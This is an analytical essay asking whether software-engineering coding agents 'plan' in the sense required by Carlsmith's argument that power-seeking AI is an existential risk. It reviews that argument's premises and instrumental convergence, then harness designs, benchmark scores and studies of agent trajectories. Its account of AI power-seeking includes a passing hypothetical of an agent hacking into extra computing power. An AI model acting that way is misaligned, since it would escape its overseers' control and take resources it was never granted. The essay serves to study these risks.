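# Do coding agents plan? Software-engineering agents and the planning condition in arguments about power-seeking AI

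## What the planning condition requires

A coding agent is a language model joined to a harness, the software that lets the model read, edit and run code over many steps. Given a bug report and a repository (the files that make up a software project), it typically looks for the relevant files, guesses at a cause, changes the code, runs some tests and tries again if they fail. Most people who watched one at work would say that it plans. Certain arguments that advanced AI systems may try to gain power over people use that word in a narrower sense. Their conclusion covers only systems that make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Whether coding agents, which look like a clear existing case, meet this condition depends on exactly what it requires.

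### Where planning enters the argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument in six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (science, hacking, military strategy), that plan, and that understand how power over people would help them. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. The third is that it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in such ways, together causing on the order of a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and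 the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

The word "planning" appears only in the first premise, but the third and fourth premises depend on it. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to pursue power because it helps with so many of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. The second claim follows from the first only if the agents recognize what would help them and act accordingly. If a system does not choose its actions by their consequences, the fact that more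 computing power would improve its chances cannot influence what it does.

Carlsmith says he uses the planning condition to pick out the kind of goal-oriented cognition that makes arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to a system's behaviour. He allows that someone might rebuild the argument with less about plans and more about how training generalises to new situations, but he thinks it is strongest when it assumes planning. Thorstad rejects the argument, and his main objection is that even agents that want some power need not want it to the point of catastrophe, much as most people want money but do not rob banks. He also remarks in passing that many defences of instrumental convergence assume that AI systems are well modelled as having and optimising goals, and that this may not be obvious.

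So a coding agent that failed the planning condition would fall outside this argument. Meeting the condition would satisfy only one part of the first premise, and the agent might still lack strategic awareness, Carlsmith's term for a model of the world broad enough to include the uses of power.

### The definition and its cases

Carlsmith bases his definition on a familiar kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. He divides this thinking into two parts, having a model of how actions cause outcomes and using it to select actions whose outcomes rate well on some criteria. The criteria are the person's objectives and can be arbitrarily complicated.

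People dispute whether humans really do this, and Carlsmith does not try to settle the question. He holds that what matters is whether humans do something "close enough" to justify predicting their behaviour, at least sometimes, with the two parts in mind, and he applies the same standard to machines. The standard does not require a particular algorithm or form of representation. He speaks as though systems that meet it actually plan, since by hypothesis any remaining difference would not affect a prediction.

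So a coding agent could still be planning even if it contained nothing but learned associations. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that all complex cognition consists of simpler steps. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is a reflex and planning a trip is not, but finding reflex-like pieces in a behaviour does not settle which of the two the whole behaviour resembles. To show that the agent does not plan, a critic would need evidence that predictions based on planning go wrong.

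Predictive success can't be enough on its own, though, because thermostats would then qualify. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts a thermostat's behavior well on an ordinary day, but Carlsmith excludes thermostats because they do nothing close enough to planning with a model of the world. One way to reconcile this with his standard (he does not spell it out) is to say that the predictions that matter are about changed circumstances, where an action no longer has its usual effect. For example, a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep switching the air conditioner on as the room gets colder, whereas a planner who knew about the rewiring would stop.

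The planning condition leaves out many properties that people associate with agency. A system can meet it without explicitly representing an objective function, and even if describing the system as maximising expected utility isn't helpful. Its objectives can be complex or short-term, and they can change from one situation to the next. The system can plan only some of the time and learn nothing while it runs, and observers may find it hard to tell when it is planning.

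Two further exemptions matter for coding agents. First, none of a planner's interacting parts has to plan on its own, so a language model and its harness could qualify together even if the model alone did not. Second, a planner need not have aims before somebody gives it a task or after the task ends, so a coding agent that gets a bug report, works for an hour and stops can still qualify.

Carlsmith illustrates the standard with examples. MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. He also counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. Thermostats, bottlecaps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills and robots that twitch at random do not qualify. He leaves open whether AlphaStar and GPT-3 do. AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft with complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but he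 cannot say how far it does anything like representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. A system like GPT-3, an early large language model, might do something like planning as it produces text, even if the text doesn't show it.

He rules out a system that merely writes plans down. A language model that continues the words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" has produced a plan, but it did not choose its words to bring about an outcome it favours.

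A coding agent resembles examples on both sides of this list. Like AlphaStar, it carries out long, flexible sequences of actions, which a trained network produces with no visible search over alternatives. Like the business-plan writer, it produces plans as text, often a to-do list at the start of a run. By Carlsmith's standard, the to-do list counts as planning only if it turns out to guide what the agent does.

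### Capacity, control and follow-through

In a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith takes the old condition apart. Among the things an AI would need before it sought power in the worrying way, he lists a capacity for agentic planning, which he now describes as searching over plans for achieving outcomes, choosing between them by some criteria and executing the choice. He lists separately that planning must drive the behaviour in the case at hand. A third requirement is enough coherence over time that the system carries out the plan it chose and does not drift off after something else. (A fourth, that its search must include options for going rogue, belongs with strategic awareness.)

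A system can meet one of the first two requirements without meeting the other. A language model may be able to write a decent business plan without choosing its words by comparing their predicted effects with those of other words. Humans, too, can plan but often act on something else. They also fail the coherence requirement when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. Carlsmith's earlier post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* states the control requirement most sharply. It counts a system as trying to take over only if the system chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. Similarly, to meet the planning condition, a coding agent would roughly have to choose a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards a passing test suite.

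Carlsmith thinks existing agents already satisfy many of his prerequisites "at least in weak forms": planning capacity, planning-driven behaviour, coherent execution and some concern for outcomes. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue options or care about outcomes far enough ahead. He illustrates the last point with a coding task due in ten minutes, where hacking into extra computing power might help in principle but there might be no time to do it. He presents these views as opinion, and his argument doesn't depend much on them, because his main claim is that companies are trying to build agents that meet the conditions anyway. One of his examples is a system that can "do this week-long coding project".

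A careful author's opinion is a reasonable starting point, but "weak forms" is a broad term. It could include a coding agent that can plan but does so on only one step in fifty.

### Two readings of the same behaviour

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training coding agents to predict results before they act. In an example from the paper, one of 242 tests fails because of a bug in code that parses dates. An agent can make the test pass by changing what the parsing function returns, but other parts of the project call that function, so the change will break a test that used to pass. Adding a default value fixes the bug without affecting anything else. Two agents could submit identical code with this fix but reach it differently. One might consider changing the return value, expect that to break the callers, and reject it. The other might make that change, run the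 full test suite, see the broken test, and try something else.

On the planning reading, coding agents choose actions by what they expect those actions to achieve, at least often enough to matter. The strongest form of this reading grants that agents have habits, make bad predictions and depend on tests. Human programmers depend on tests too, and running a test to find out whether a guess was right is itself an action chosen for its expected result. The reading requires only that an agent would have acted differently if it had expected something different.

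The philosophy paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues more generally that placing a language model in a suitable architecture yields "full-fledged planning agents", in which the model works out plans that promote the agent's goals given its beliefs. Its example is a simulated town whose inhabitants use a language model to observe, reflect and plan. The argument relies heavily on the intended functions of the architecture's parts, but a component designed to plan might still produce text that changes nothing. A better argument appeals to training. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) point out in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* that a model can predict the next line of a function more easily if it has learned what the function means, and that later training on test results also encourages it to learn this. On this view, training would tend to produce an internal model of what programs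 do whether or not anyone set out to build one.

The pattern-completion reading holds that coding agents are like the second agent, or less than that. Agents fix bugs that nobody had reported when their training ended, so they can't just be pasting in memorised patches, as the weak form of the reading claims. In the strong form, the agent follows familiar repair routines from one stage to the next and uses remembered code from popular projects to decide where to look, while any apparent foresight comes from the tests and tools. On this view, each action is a response to the last output, and the whole system homes in on working code much as a thermostat homes in on a temperature, though with an enormous repertoire of responses.

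Each part of this has defenders. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fall back on "internalized workflows" from training when nobody gives them a plan. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that strong benchmark scores partly reflect memory of the surface features of well-known repositories. Ge and colleagues go furthest, stating that most existing coding agents "never look ahead". They say this to motivate their method and do not report it as a result. They can point out that training on final test outcomes does not directly train an agent to predict what a single action will do, but this leaves open whether the agent learns to do so indirectly.

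Resolve rates, the share of tasks on which an agent's final code passes the hidden tests, cannot show which of the two readings is right, for the reason the date-parsing example gives. Neither can the agent's own account of its reasoning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) makes both points with an experiment outside programming. Its 50 tasks were written in ordinary language, and each had a hidden formal model that could check every action. A plan counted as valid only if each action was possible in the state where the system took it and the last state satisfied the goal. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write out the whole plan in advance, and 40% when it acted step by step. The environment did not cause this gap, because an agent acting step by step could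 always have read the task, written the whole plan first and then followed it.

That result fits the idea that an action loop can make a language model more reactive and less of a planner, but it is a poor guide to current coding agents. The models included the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and one impossible move ended the run, whereas a coding agent can usually continue after a failed test. Validity is also a measure of how good a plan is, while Carlsmith's condition is about whether planning produced the behaviour. An agent that plans badly is still planning, and a lookup table could return valid plans without doing any planning.

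### What each reading predicts

If the readings lead to the same predictions about ordinary runs, they have to lead to different predictions about disturbed runs, as with the rewired thermostat. Researchers have found four useful things to disturb or inspect.

Many harnesses put a written plan in the model's instructions: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch. Liu and colleagues deleted this plan and told the agent only to make the changes that the bug report called for. A routine learned in training would survive the deletion as well as an ability to plan would, so success without the written plan doesn't distinguish a planner from a pattern-completer. The two should differ in the steps they take. A planner should vary its steps with the problem, skipping the reproduction test when the bug report already gives the location and overriding an instruction that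 puts the steps in an order that makes no sense. A pattern-completer should follow the same sequence on easy and hard bugs, or drop steps for reasons unrelated to the bug. Liu and colleagues report some of each, and even a sequence that adapts to difficulty could come from a learned routine with different steps for easy and hard bugs.

Disguising the code tests whether an agent relies on memory. Chen and colleagues rewrite a repository so that it runs exactly as before, but its names, the order of its definitions and the wording of the bug report all change. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. On the planning reading, the agent should take longer to find its way around and then do about as well, because each edit still has the same consequences. On the pattern-completion reading, it should do worse, because the cues that prompted the remembered fix are gone. But good names are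 also informative, and a human programmer would be slower without them, so a drop in scores proves little unless the same disguise is also tried on bugs too recent for the model to have seen in training. If the disguise simply makes tasks harder, scores should fall on those as well. Chen and colleagues ran that comparison, and scores fell on the familiar tasks but held steady on the recent ones. This is what one would expect if memory had been helping on the familiar tasks, and also if agents can manage without it.

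The most direct test is to ask the agent for forecasts. Before each action, the agent predicts the result, and running the action shows whether it was right. In Ge and colleagues' scheme, the agent summarizes the current state in one sentence, predicts whether the next check will pass and whether the command will exit cleanly, and says whether it trusts its own prediction. If the agent plans, its forecasts should be more accurate than guessing the same outcome every time (in the middle of debugging, "it will fail" may be right most of the time), and it should drop actions that it expects to go badly. If it only completes patterns, its forecasts should either be poor or be accurate but have no effect on which action it takes, because it produces them only to fit the format. An agent of the latter kind would have Carlsmith's capacity, but that capacity would not control its actions. Ge and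 colleagues raised forecast accuracy from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning, which shows that a coding agent can learn to look ahead but not how much an ordinary one does.

The remaining approach examines the network's internal activations rather than what the agent writes. Researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a piece of information from those activations. If agents plan, the activations should carry information about how an edit will turn out before the edit exists, whereas if agents complete patterns, the activations should mostly reflect the text so far. Silva and colleagues report probes that predict the outcome of edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead with better than chance accuracy. This appears to favour planning, but a probe that had only learned to detect hard bugs could also beat chance, because a hard bug is likely to be unsolved both now and 25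 steps later. A probe can also show that information is present without showing that the network uses it to choose an action. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the agent does something different.

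## How a coding agent works, from SWE-agent to terminal tools

Each of these tests disturbs or inspects one part of a coding agent, so its result is hard to interpret without knowing what the other parts do. On Carlsmith's account, a model and its harness can plan jointly. But an agent whose foresight comes entirely from its harness would lose it in a different harness, whereas a model that can look ahead itself would keep that ability.

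### The loop

Almost all coding agents run the same loop. The harness sends the model text containing general instructions, a description of the available tools and the task. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to use a tool, for example to print a file or run a test. The harness carries out the request, adds the reply and the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a TypeError in main.py. The model requests the file, then sends a patch for line 42, then requests a test run. The history it receives gets longer at each step.

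The model keeps nothing between these calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex sends the whole conversation with every request so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store it. An intention the model forms at step 3 can therefore affect step 10 only if it left a trace in the history or the files, or if the model works it out again from the same text. Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, so a researcher who reads a trajectory can't see all of that text and may miss the part that contained the plan.

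The model usually decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops working on an ordinary request when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Research harnesses typically add a "submit" command and a limit on steps, as *SWE-Master* (2026) describes.

### The formal version

Researchers who train coding agents often describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment. In the version in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the hidden state z covers the file system, the source code and any running processes. An action a is a command that the model writes. The transition probability T(z′ | z, a) is the chance that action a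 turns state z into state z′. The agent doesn't see z′, only an observation o, which consists of the command's printed output and its exit code. Its history at step t is

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and its policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action after that history. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected total reward, which for coding tasks often comes only at the end, when the tests pass or fail.

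Much of the state is hidden from the agent. A repository can hold thousands of files, and *daVinci-Dev* (2026) says the task takes many steps because the agent doesn't know at first which files matter. The agent can print a file to learn about the repository without changing it. When it edits a file, it often can't tell from the edit alone whether the change was a good one.

A textbook planner for this kind of problem keeps a belief bₜ, which assigns a probability to every possible state given the history. If the only reward comes at the end, it chooses the action a that maximises

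Σₒ P(o | bₜ, a) · V(bₜ₊₁)

where P(o | bₜ, a) is the probability of seeing o after taking action a, bₜ₊₁ is the belief after taking o into account, and V is the chance of eventually succeeding from there. These are the two parts of Carlsmith's definition. P is a model of what actions lead to, and V rates the results. The formula also explains why a planner would run a test that changes no code: some possible results would alter its belief enough to change what it does next.

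But the policy π(a | h) doesn't require a P or a V. A huge table that listed an action for every history would also be a policy, so the fact that researchers describe coding agents as decision processes is no evidence that the agents plan. On the planning reading, the trained network computes something like P and V to choose an action, whereas on the pattern-completion reading it has learned to map histories directly to actions.

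### Where the designs put the planning

In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's internal abilities, the infrastructure the harness provides, and the code an agent writes for its own use as it works, such as a temporary test. Parts of a plan could sit in any of the three, and the balance between them has shifted since 2024.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed that the models of the time handled an ordinary command line badly, so they built a set of simpler commands. A search returned at most 50 results, and the model was told to narrow any query that matched more. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, and a linter (a program that finds errors in code without running it) rejected edits that broke the syntax. The harness also shortened all but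 the last five outputs to a single line each. With this interface, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18% of a 300-task subset of the benchmark SWE-bench, compared with 11% using a plain shell.

SWE-agent's default prompt also contains the written repair workflow that Liu and colleagues later deleted. They describe it as only advisory, since nothing in the harness enforces it. SWE-agent's programmers thus supplied the outline of the work and many of the precautions, having foreseen that models would make bad edits and be overwhelmed by search results. The model decided everything specific to the bug, including which files to open, what to suspect and when to submit.

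Members of the same team later cut the design down to mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and has the shell as its only tool. Its history simply grows with every step, and according to Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of 13 agents' source code, the agent crashes if the history exceeds what the model can read. The developers say models have become more capable, so much of the 2024 tooling is no longer necessary. The model must now catch its own syntax errors and write search commands that don't print thousands of lines. Liu and colleagues list mini-SWE-agent among the harnesses that state the repair workflow in the prompt, so the model is still given an outline.

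Other research designs put more of the planning in the harness. Agentless runs every bug through localisation, repair and validation, in an order its programmers fixed in advance. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) note in *Harness Engineering* that it was competitive with agent loops on the 300-task subset. Because a fixed order did about as well, an agent's sensible order of work is slightly weaker evidence of planning. SWE-Search instead adds an AlphaGo-style tree search over alternative runs. This is closer to a visible search over plans than anything in an ordinary agent loop, but the search is part of the harness.

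The terminal tools of 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Code and Codex, work on a user's own projects. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including these two, and divide each into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, orchestration of helper agents, and extensions. None of the seven is a planner, but the terminal tools do offer aids to planning, and the model supplies most of the content of the plans.

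The simplest aid is a to-do list. Codex has a tool called update_plan, and Claude Code has similar tools for creating and updating tasks. The model writes the list and the harness stores it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness in which they could switch such parts on and off. Theirs asks the model for a plan on the first turn and attaches the current version to every later input, separately from the history. A plan can't get buried under error messages that way. So if the agent sticks to its plan for 100 steps, the harness deserves part of the credit for the coherence that Carlsmith requires. (Switching the list off hurt the weakest of their four models and mostly raised costs for the two strongest.)

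Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the model reads the project and proposes a plan, and the user decides whether it should go ahead or think again. The model changes nothing until the user approves.

The main agent can divide the work by giving a subtask to a helper agent, another instance of the model that has its own history and, as Anthropic defines it, reports only to the main agent. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Claude's agent toolkit also let the model write a script that launches up to 1,000 helpers in total, 16 at a time, and passes results between them. The model can ignore a to-do list, but once it launches a script, the harness executes it as written, so the plan controls what happens next. It remains an open question whether the model chose that script over others because of what it expected the script to achieve.

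A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long runs the agent replaces its history with a summary and works from that. In the versions that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested, Claude Code did this at about 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Codex at about 245,000. In the main.py example, a summary that omits the decision about line 42 may leave the agent unaware that it had settled on a fix. One that omits the test output may leave it unaware that the fix failed. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's summarising service a set of 15,000 items and said in advance that they would only ask whether particular items belonged to the set. The answers after summarising were close to random guesses. A summary can therefore lose information even when the service has been told what will matter later. Few repairs depend on remembering 15,000 separate facts, however, so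 the test is weak evidence of how often agents lose their plans. Codex's newer summaries also contain an encrypted part, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell what was kept.

Harnesses also enforce habits that an observer could mistake for the model's prudence. The harness that Fan and colleagues built blocks edits to any file the agent hasn't read, so we can't learn anything about the model from seeing the agent read files before editing them. The harness also checks each edited Python file for errors, prompts the agent to try something else after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical failures. Barbaste and colleagues found "verify-on-stop guards" in production harnesses too.

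### How benchmarks score agents, and what agents can do

SWE-bench, the benchmark that shaped most of this work, consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report and the repository as it stood before the human fix. When it submits a patch, the evaluators apply it and run tests that the agent has not seen. The tests check that the reported problem is fixed and that existing features still work. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators judged to have clear descriptions, correct tests and solvable problems. SWE-bench's maintainers also run different models in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score reflect the models.

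Unlike a thermostat, which can read the temperature it regulates, a coding agent on SWE-bench never sees the results of the tests that determine its score. It can react only to substitutes, such as the project's existing tests or a script it writes, and it has to judge whether passing those means the fix is complete. This slightly supports the view that the agent plans, because picking a good substitute takes some idea of what correct behaviour would be. But bug reports often include a few lines of code that trigger the bug, and turning those into a test is a familiar routine.

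In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since superseded, later resolved 74% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, using only a shell. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of progress. By September 2026, closed models from big companies were no longer the only ones performing at this level. Fan and colleagues ran Nemotron-3 550B, whose weights anyone can download, with only a shell for workspace actions. It resolved 69.4% of SWE-bench Verified at an average of $1.11 per task. The same setup completed 50.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that an agent must complete from start to finish on a command line. Even a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, resolved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified after Ge and colleagues trained it to forecast.

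Given a clear report about an established Python project, a current coding agent will usually produce a working fix without help. The leading models are now too capable for SWE-bench Verified to measure, and OpenAI stopped using it for them in 2026, partly because of contamination. Whether an agent solves a particular task in a single run also depends partly on luck. When Yang and colleagues repeated their run six times, the average score hardly changed, but many tasks were solved in some runs but not others.

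### One repair, step by step

Liu and colleagues show a successful nine-step run by SWE-agent using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The bug was in nanops.py, a file name that Python data libraries use for functions that compute sums, averages and the like while handling missing values ("NaN", for "not a number"). Each step makes sense on both readings.

| Step | What the agent did | Planning reading | Pattern-completion reading |
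|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened nanops.py | It inferred from the symptoms where the fault must be | The wording of the report, or memory of the project, cued a familiar file |
| 2 | Wrote a test to reproduce the bug | It wanted a signal that would tell a good fix from a bad one | The prompt lists reproduction as the next stage |
| 3 | Ran the test | It expected a failure that would confirm its diagnosis | Running a test is what comes after writing one |
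| 4 | Edited nanops.py | It picked the change that it predicted would remove the failure | It produced the code that usually accompanies this kind of error |
| 5–7 | Wrote and ran a more comprehensive test | It suspected that the patch would break on inputs the earlier test left out | Trying edge cases is a stock part of validation |
| 8 | Edited the file again to handle corner cases | It worked out what the first patch had missed and what would cure it | It responded to the latest output |
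| 9 | Ran the test again | It wanted to know whether the second edit had worked before committing to it | An edit cues another test run |

The order of the stages is weak evidence for either side, because the prompt specified exactly this order. But the agent didn't always follow it. In another SWE-agent run under the same instructions, the agent spent its first four steps on a reproduction script before looking at the code. In a third, it patched the code at step 4 and submitted without writing a test. Both of those fixes failed. DeepSeek-R1 also followed the instructed plan less closely than the other three models in the study, so a run as orderly as the nanops.py one isn't typical of it.

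In step 1, the agent went straight to the right file. How impressive that is depends on what was in the bug report. If the report included the function's name, a text search would have been enough. If it described only symptoms, the agent either reasoned from them to the file or remembered where such bugs occur in that project, and we can't tell which from a list of its actions.

Steps 5 to 8 are the best candidate for foresight. The agent already had a patch and a test, and it could have rerun that test and submitted. Instead it wrote a broader test and then changed the patch. If it wrote the broader test because it expected certain inputs to cause trouble, then step 5 is the kind of action that the planner's formula favours, because it changes no application code but could affect what the agent decides to do next. If it wrote the test out of habit and learned of the corner cases only from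 Python's output, then step 8 was a reaction. The same nine actions would appear in the record either way. To tell the two cases apart, we would need a prediction, made before the test ran, of which inputs would fail.

The agent submitted its patch after step 9, with only the results of its own tests as evidence that it worked. On the planning reading, it judged that the patch would pass tests it couldn't see, while on the pattern-completion reading, it stopped because repairs normally end with a passing test.

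## What recorded runs show

A single run like the nanops.py repair can be explained by either planning or a fixed routine, but a large collection of runs might not fit both explanations. Researchers can count how often agents do things a planner would have no reason to do, and how often they do things a fixed routine would be unlikely to produce. Since 2025 several teams have collected runs, sorted the steps into categories and compared successful runs with failed ones. The results in this section come from observing agents without intervening, so most of them are correlations.

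### Stated reasons and actions

The thoughts that agents write before their actions can be evidence of a plan only if they relate to those actions. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) checked this by hand in 120 runs, 40 from each of three agents. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, worked on Java bugs, while AutoCodeRover and OpenHands worked on the 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The runs contained 2,822 rounds of thought, action and result. The researchers sorted the actions into eight types, such as searching, reproducing the bug and running tests. They also labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring items by how they were related, for example whether an action carried out the thought before it.

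The agents' thoughts and actions matched between 96% and 99% of the time. Mismatches were more common in failed runs than in successful ones, at 3.5% versus 1.0% for OpenHands and 4.8% versus none for AutoCodeRover. A single mismatch could make a run much longer. On one bug, RepairAgent had a plausible fix, set out to refine it and then proposed an empty edit. The correct patch was available at iteration 6, but the run went on until iteration 38.

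The high rate of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model typically writes the thought and then the action in the same reply, so an action that merely continues the text naturally will match. Carlsmith's coherence requirement also needs a plan stated at step 3 to shape what happens at step 10. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled only neighbouring steps, because longer-range links are hard to label reliably. *Meta-Task* (2026) provides some evidence that these longer-range links are fragile. In its analysis of 146 failed runs on command-line tasks, the main problem in 47.3% was that the agent lost track of the task's constraints when a summary replaced the earlier history.

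### The order of the work

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at whole runs instead of neighbouring steps. They ran SWE-agent and OpenHands with four models each (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model) on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 4,000 runs. Their method, Graphectory, turns each run into a graph in which every distinct action is a node. One set of edges records the order of actions in time, and another how directories, files and blocks of code contain one another. If the agent repeats an action, an edge loops back to the earlier node.

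A program then labels each action as localisation (L), patching (P) or validation (V) and shortens the run to a string. For one Django bug, SWE-agent's run with Devstral became L₅P₅LPV, or five localisation actions, five patching actions and then one each of localisation, patching and validation. Its run with DeepSeek-V3 became L₆P. Both runs fixed the bug, although the DeepSeek-V3 run never tested its patch.

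Successful runs usually went from localisation to patching to validation, and almost always ended in validation. Failed runs often ended while the agent was still searching or patching. This order in successful runs may not reflect planning by the agent, because the prompts of both harnesses lay out much the same order. The labelling rules also produce some of it, since they count running tests as localisation before the agent's first code edit and as validation afterwards. Validation can therefore hardly ever come before patching.

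The same rules count reproduction as localisation, which makes it hard to say how often agents reproduce a bug before editing. Individual runs are more informative. In the Devstral run on the Django bug, the agent wrote a reproduction test at step 5, made a series of edits, and first ran the test at step 13. Bouzenia and Pradel noticed that OpenHands similarly wrote reproduction tests without checking that they revealed the bug. An agent that planned to confirm its diagnosis would have run the test before changing anything, while one that wrote the test because the prompt lists one would have had no particular reason to.

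A planner should also adapt its work to the problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined this in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 runs on SWE-bench Verified by 19 agents built from 8 harnesses and 14 models, ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. They labeled each step with one of 13 symbols that record both the action and its outcome, so a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different symbols.

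Agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). But each agent seemed to start editing at about the same point whatever the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus started immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands waited about nine or ten steps. The share of steps spent on validation also hardly changed with the size of the fix. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents apply a fixed strategy regardless of the task.

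That would be a serious problem for the planning reading, but the measurement is poorly suited to this purpose. They plotted six of the agents against the number of lines changed in a fix, which an agent can't know when it starts. They also show that the size of a fix is an unreliable guide to difficulty, since all 19 agents failed on 12 tasks that needed at most ten changes in one file.

Liu, Chen and colleagues judged each bug's difficulty by human estimates of how long the fix would take, and found that most of their agents took more actions and explored more widely on harder bugs. This is weak evidence of planning, because an agent that simply kept reacting until its tests passed would also take longer on harder bugs. Extra work before anything has gone wrong would be better evidence. There is a hint of this in Claude Sonnet 4's successful SWE-agent runs, which shared a pattern of at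 least one localisation action before the first patch on easy bugs and at least six on medium ones. The pattern for hard bugs doesn't fit this trend.

With more recent models, users can set the amount of reasoning, which allows a different comparison. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used a rule-based program to sort the tool calls in 143,209 runs, from 125 configurations of 117 models, into ten kinds of operation. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked in Claude Code, raising the reasoning setting from low to extra high increased the average run from 31 actions to 54. More than half of the extra actions were exploring and reading. The agent reviewed its own changes after the last edit in 67% of runs, up from 13%, while the number of actions after the last productive step did not grow.

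When this model reasons more, it spends much of the extra effort gathering information, as an agent following the planner's formula would. But training could also have taught the model to follow a longer routine at the higher reasoning setting, and the jump in final reviews looks a little like such a routine.

### After a failed test

If coding agents plan, a failed test should change what they believe and therefore what they do. Agents do usually respond to results. In the runs that Bouzenia and Pradel labelled, a result had no influence on RepairAgent's next action 0.9% of the time in successful runs and 6.5% in failed ones. RepairAgent repeated an action unchanged 5.3% of the time in successful runs and 11.3% in failed ones. Its thoughts also became repetitive in failed runs. It would write that the last fix had failed and that it needed a new one, without saying why the fix had failed.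 Trying a new patch without a new hypothesis is roughly what trial and error would look like.

Other runs look more like revision. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe one in which SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 edited code in the mathematics library SymPy, reread it for further bugs, and reran its reproduction script. The script showed that the bug was still there, so the agent tried a different repair and eventually succeeded. In another run, the agent made an edit, then restored the original file when tests failed. By contrast, Devstral issued 183 failing text-replacement commands on a single file before the run hit its cost limit.

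Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, moved back and forth between reading and testing more than most of the others, so returning to an earlier phase isn't in itself a sign of trouble. But phase labels can't show whether an agent that goes back to localisation has a new theory of the bug or is rereading the same file with the old one.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, come closest to answering this. They studied 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs used three harnesses and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and settled every label. For each failed run, the labels mark the decisive error (the one that led to the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible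 sign that something was wrong.

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of the time after the point of no return repairing the wrong problem. It had detected that something was wrong but misidentified the cause, and it kept trying plausible repairs for a median of 21 steps. In another 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the same unsuccessful approach. Together, these two behaviours accounted for 68% of all the steps that agents wasted after the point of no return.

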